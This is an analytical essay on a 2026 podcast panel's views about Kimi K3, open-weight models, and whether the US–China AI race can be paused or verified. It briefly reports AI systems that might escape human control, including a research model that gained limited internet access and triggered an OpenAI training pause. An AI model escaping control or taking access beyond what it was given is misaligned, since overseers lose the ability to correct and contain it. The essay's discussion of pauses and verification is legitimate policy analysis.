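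One panellist said he was "not at all convinced" that K3 owed even a substantial part of its performance to distillation, and that the idea "just doesn't smell right". Blundin agreed. He had said earlier that people in China could have used Claude Opus 4.8 to create K3, but he was talking about AI writing faster code for training its successor, not distillation. Moonshot AI says an early version of K3 did most of that work in the later stages of development.

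The amount of text gives the sceptics some support. At 5,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of the right text can matter a lot late in training. DeepSeek showed this when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, to train much smaller models to reason well. The panel may be right about K3, but a sense that something is off is weak evidence either way.

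On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

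If the American official is right, part of K3's ability came from models trained on chips China can't buy, which makes K3 weaker evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency.

### How far behind open models are

Ismail said K3 had made frontier intelligence "a totally perishable asset" with a shelf life of weeks. He argued that by the time a large company has formed a committee to evaluate a model, the model is already generations old. He therefore expected the value to move to systems that let a company swap one model for another.

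Most estimates put open-weight models months behind closed ones. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models from January 2026. Before K3 came out, yaroslavvb estimated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind, based on Artificial Analysis scores. The widest gap on that measure was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3.

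*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months, and always by at least four.

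A lead of three to ten months is short for a company that has spent billions on it, so Ismail was right that the asset loses its value, but he expected this to happen too soon. A customer who needs the best model for difficult work will still pay for it during those months, and Mostaque himself expected OpenAI's revenue to keep rising. Ismail's advice to make models easy to swap is sensible even if the lead lasts half a year.

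Many jobs don't need the best model. DoorDash's technology chief said in a second Fortune (2026) article that the delivery company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi because it is better and cheaper for it. The five most-used models that week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, were all Chinese. This is the strongest evidence that Chinese open models help American businesses.

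### After the release

During the episode, Blundin imagined the White House debating whether to negotiate with Beijing to keep K3's weights private, and doubted it would move quickly enough. Moonshot AI released the weights on 27 July as planned (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Diamandis had planned to upgrade the Mac Studio computers on which he ran an earlier Kimi model, and expected that "everybody will". Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips working together. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) found in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that K3 doesn't fit on a standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, though it does fit on one with the newer B300s. So for most companies, independence from OpenAI and Anthropic means renting K3 from another provider.

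The tenfold price cut that Mostaque predicted had not happened by 30 July, when every company offering K3 on OpenRouter still charged at least as much as Moonshot AI's own $3 and $15. Engineers had had only three days to adapt their systems. The licence may have been another obstacle, since it restricts hosting by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to the newsletter writer roo (2026).

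American companies did start building on the model. By late August, Applied Compute was letting customers retrain all of K3's weights on its service (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*). This gives businesses that can afford it the control over their own AI that the panel had promised.

Diamandis had also asked whether Washington would restrict Chinese open models. Earlier American limits mostly covered government devices. Texas and New York, for example, barred DeepSeek from theirs in early 2025. The September accusations were about how Chinese companies train their models, and did not themselves stop Americans from using those models.

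Open weights also help attackers. Mostaque predicted in July that open models capable of serious cyberattacks would appear within a quarter or two, and advised talented graduates to found cyber-defence companies. A report of 29 October, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

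## Whether the race can be slowed: regulation, pauses and agreement with China

Open models that help attackers are one reason to want AI development to slow until defences catch up, but the Moonshots panel mostly thinks nobody can slow it. The clearest argument for this view came from Mo Gawdat, a guest who was formerly chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. In mid-2023 he told Diamandis that the AI race was a prisoner's dilemma, according to Ray Data Co's *AI Expert's Urgent Wake-Up Call*, a summary of episode 51.

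In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, so both act selfishly and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint. The invented numbers below show how well the United States does in each case.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
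| America races | 5 | 2 |

Racing is better for America whatever China does. If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

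Gawdat's example was Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to Gawdat, Pichai answered "I can't". Pichai was less absolute in public, telling the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Governments can punish a company that breaks a pause, so they can resolve the dilemma within one country, but not between two.

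Musk and Mostaque both signed that letter. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier, which rather supports Gawdat.

A year later, at Diamandis's Abundance Summit, Gawdat said that fear and greed made slowing down impossible (Ray Data Co's *AI Panel Discussion* (2024)). In the table, fear corresponds to the 0 and greed to the 5. He was still hopeful about the long run, because he believes that the dangerous period is the one in which people control powerful AI, and that more intelligent creatures have more respect for other life. Humans, however, are the most intelligent species so far and have wiped out many others. Louie was similarly hopeful when he compared AI to a nine-year-old who needed to grow up.

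### Schmidt's small disaster

Schmidt also thinks AI is unstoppable. In episode 241, where he argued for winning the race, he called it "not stoppable or controllable by any government" or any single company. "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down," he said near the end. He does want some limits, and said the suicides of 13-year-olds because of chatbots needed immediate attention.

In the same conversation, transcribed by The Singju Post, he predicted that American and Chinese leaders would one day meet to deal with AI together. He thought this might take a tragedy, hopefully a small one, such as a biological attack aided by AI. He stressed that he expected this but did not endorse it.

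These views are compatible if no government can control AI alone but two might manage it together. Schmidt attributes the delay to governments being busy and following public sentiment. That obstacle is easier to overcome than a prisoner's dilemma, since leaders can start paying attention without waiting for a rival to do the same.

Diamandis used Chernobyl as his comparison, and its history suggests what such a meeting might achieve. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards, but they did not agree to stop building reactors. A small AI disaster might similarly lead to a hotline and shared incident reports, which would be useful but would not slow the race.

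### "Pauseism was never going to work"

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The panel discussed the news in Moonshots' *Financializing Super Intelligence, Amazon's $50B Late Fee* (2026), episode 235. Diamandis described the old pledge as a promise not to train advanced AI unless safety was guaranteed, which was more than Anthropic had promised. He found the change concerning but accepted the company's logic that holding back makes no sense if everyone else is rushing ahead.

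One panelist welcomed the end of the pledge, saying "Pauseism was never going to work" and calling the new policy more honest. The transcript has no speaker labels, but Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 235* attributes the surrounding argument to Wissner-Gross. The panelist said that the 2023 campaign for a six-month pause had, if anything, "functioned as an accelerant to capabilities", and that safety had not caught up. But no leading lab paused in 2023, so the campaign's outcome can't show what a pause would have done for safety.

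His account of Anthropic's history is better evidence. People who thought OpenAI was neglecting safety left to found a safety company. They decided they needed their own models to study, then money to train them, then revenue to attract investors, and they became another competitor at the frontier. This shows how competition changes a cautious company that acts alone. An agreement that also bound its competitors would remove much of the pressure to keep up with them.

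Wissner-Gross expects competition to produce safety, because rival labs, and perhaps rival nations, would stop any one superintelligence from dominating the world, much as a separation of powers restrains a government. He said "it takes an entire civilization to align a superintelligence", where "align" means to make it reliably pursue what people want. Another panelist couldn't see how safety would emerge from competition. The comparison with government also leaves out the constitution and the courts, which limit what each branch may do.

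Blundin wanted AI to be regulated, and said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "legitimately pissed" at having to give up his standards because there were no rules. Blundin thought the world had perhaps a few months to start registering AI agents, uses and chips, through NATO, the United Nations or Congress. Ismail replied that these were probably the three most toothless bodies on the planet, and that the panel should assume they would do nothing. Blundin's proposal deserves some weight because he invests in start-ups that rules could burden. A chip register is also one of the main things an agreement to slow down would need.

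In July 2026, Mostaque also urged safety regulation of humanoid robots, citing a 70-kilogram model that he said could punch four times harder than Mike Tyson (*Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment*).

Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, raised a more general objection in February, when the panel discussed whether AI could or should be paused. He said he had told a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating maths (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). Although a government can't withdraw a published equation, it can restrict the chips that do the calculations, as the United States has done since 2022.

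### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

On 4 June 2026, three months after episode 235, Anthropic returned to the idea of a pause in *When AI builds itself*, which warns of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. Anthropic said that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, though people still chose which problems to work on. The company thought full self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for and could increase the risk of humans losing control.

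Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It said it would expect to pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so verifiably, but argued that a pause by one lab would only change who was in front. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

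A company that never intended to pause could set the same conditions, so Anthropic's later actions matter. Later in 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* noted that Anthropic published this on a Monday and released two new frontier models the next day. The releases are consistent with its conditions, since nobody else had agreed to stop, but they show that the conditions don't restrict Anthropic until others sign.

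The proposal drew criticism from opposite directions. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) pointed out that humans were still around three years after the 2023 letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. Those facts count against predictions of disaster by 2026, but they are weak evidence about AI that can build its successors, which didn't yet exist. In July, Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US and Robert Wright discussed whether "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on slowing development, had asked for too little (NonZero Newsletter (2026)).

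The reaction in China matters more for an agreement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before, at a valuation near $1 trillion. It also described the document as a call for the major labs to slow down or pause, which is stronger than asking for the option to do so. A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect Anthropic of wanting to freeze the race while it was ahead.

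### Pauses that did happen

In 2026, governments and companies showed that they can slow some parts of the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training better ones. Beijing probably saw it as part of the race.

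OpenAI went further and paused some of its work without an agreement with anyone. Axios reported that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both pauses were short, and a lab can stop for two weeks much more easily than for a year. But "impossible" is too strong, since OpenAI paused twice in two months.

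### The stag hunt

Alvin Graylin told the panel in episode 281, around August 2026, that the race was a different game, a stag hunt. In the Jean-Jacques Rousseau story that gives the game its name, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their places. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small meal and the others lose the stag. No hunter wants to leave unless he thinks another will.

Restraint can become the better choice if just one number in the table changes, so that racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5. If *p* is the chance that China restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*p* to America on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. Below that, both countries may race out of mistrust even though each would prefer that neither did.

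The disagreement is largely about how much a country gains by racing alone. Believers in what Schmidt calls the San Francisco consensus think it gains a great deal, because the first AI to improve itself would leave everyone else behind. Graylin doubts this. He argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that even a very intelligent system needs data, tools and slow physical experiments before it can discover much. He also said America was spending more than $1 trillion a year to stay 2% or 3% ahead of Chinese models on benchmarks, while China spent $50 billion to $80 billion.

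Someone can also believe in rapid self-improvement and still put the gain below 4. If Anthropic is right that self-improving AI might escape human control, the winner could lose everything along with everyone else. Schmidt's own *Superintelligence Strategy* gives another reason, arguing that a country close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejected the idea of a race in episode 216, in December 2025. He argued that a race has a finish line and a winner, whereas scientific knowledge spreads almost everywhere at once. If he is right, racing by itself gives only a short lead. That month he also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Two months later, Anthropic abandoned a similar unilateral promise.

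Both games leave out the rivalry within each country. Schmidt expects the world to support at least ten companies at the frontier. If a pause works only when all ten keep to it, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, any one company faces only a 39% chance that the other nine will all comply. For that chance to reach two-thirds, each company would have to be about 96% likely to comply. A national law that bound all of a country's labs would make the problem much closer to the two-player version.

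### What inspectors would have to see

Verification makes each side more confident that the other is holding back, and it can also make cheating less rewarding. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have a two-thirds chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing as well. The cheat then gets 2 two-thirds of the time and 5 one-third of the time, an average of 3, the same as in the stag hunt. The honest country does better than it would without inspections, because it gets 2 instead of 0 whenever inspectors succeed. Each side therefore needs only a 40% chance that the other will restrain itself, compared with two-thirds in the stag hunt.

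Anthropic warned that this would be hard, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the massive infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates monitoring, though its size should also make it easier to find. Schmidt said a standard new data centre draws around 400 megawatts and is about half a mile long, which makes it easy to see by satellite. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Outsiders also still miss most of the world's AI supercomputers, as the gaps in Epoch AI's count show.

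In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips are being used to train. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep records that let an inspector check which training run had produced them. Governments would also track chip sales, as Blundin's register would, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

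Any limit on computing power would have to fall over time. If a lab repeated the efficiency gain that Moonshot AI claims for Kimi K3, it could reach the same ability with 40% of the computation, and a smaller training run is easier to hide.

Inspection also risks revealing secrets. In the April 2026 episode transcribed in Ray Data Co's *moonshots ep248 altman attack amazon starlink opus 47 transcript* (2026), Wissner-Gross said that transparency could amount to proliferation, because full transparency would mean publishing the weights. He was more favourable to limited disclosure, such as reports on the threats a model poses. An inspection scheme would also need to limit disclosure, confirming the size of a training run without giving a rival the model.

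Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Anthropic points out that such arrangements took decades to build and doubts that there will be as much time with AI.

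### China's rules and the talks

Graylin thinks China is already more restrained than Americans assume. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that they would like to slow down but that China wouldn't, which Graylin called "complete BS". He said China regulates AI more strictly than Europe does. By his account, China's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and the country's rules cover deepfakes, addictive content and chatbots that pose as girlfriends or boyfriends. He added that Chinese labs are liable for harm their models cause.

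These rules show that Beijing is willing to make its companies wait, but they mostly concern what a model says to the public, including about politics. They don't limit how capable a model a lab may train. Graylin himself said that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much". That is a good argument that America could adopt similar rules without slowing down much, but it is weak evidence that China would accept a pause. Mostaque also said in July that approval now took about a week, down from 60 days.

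Graylin is more likely to be right when he says, as Schmidt does, that China prioritizes using AI widely over reaching AGI. The State Council's August 2025 plan is even more ambitious than he suggested, with targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and similar tools by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But he was probably wrong that only one or two Chinese labs want AGI. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have all named AGI or superintelligence as a goal.

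Official Chinese warnings about AI became much stronger in November 2026. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong reported that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. That month China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng. The essay doesn't bind the government, but the party's main journal probably wouldn't publish a fear that the leadership dismissed.

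The two governments have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree without inspections because neither wanted to give up that control.

At the end of April 2026, the Chinese experts Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders organised on Capitol Hill about AI risks that no country can manage alone. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering putting AI on the agenda of a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs. The July talks covered the dispute over distillation, but that dispute is about who gets ahead, and settling it would not require either country to slow down.
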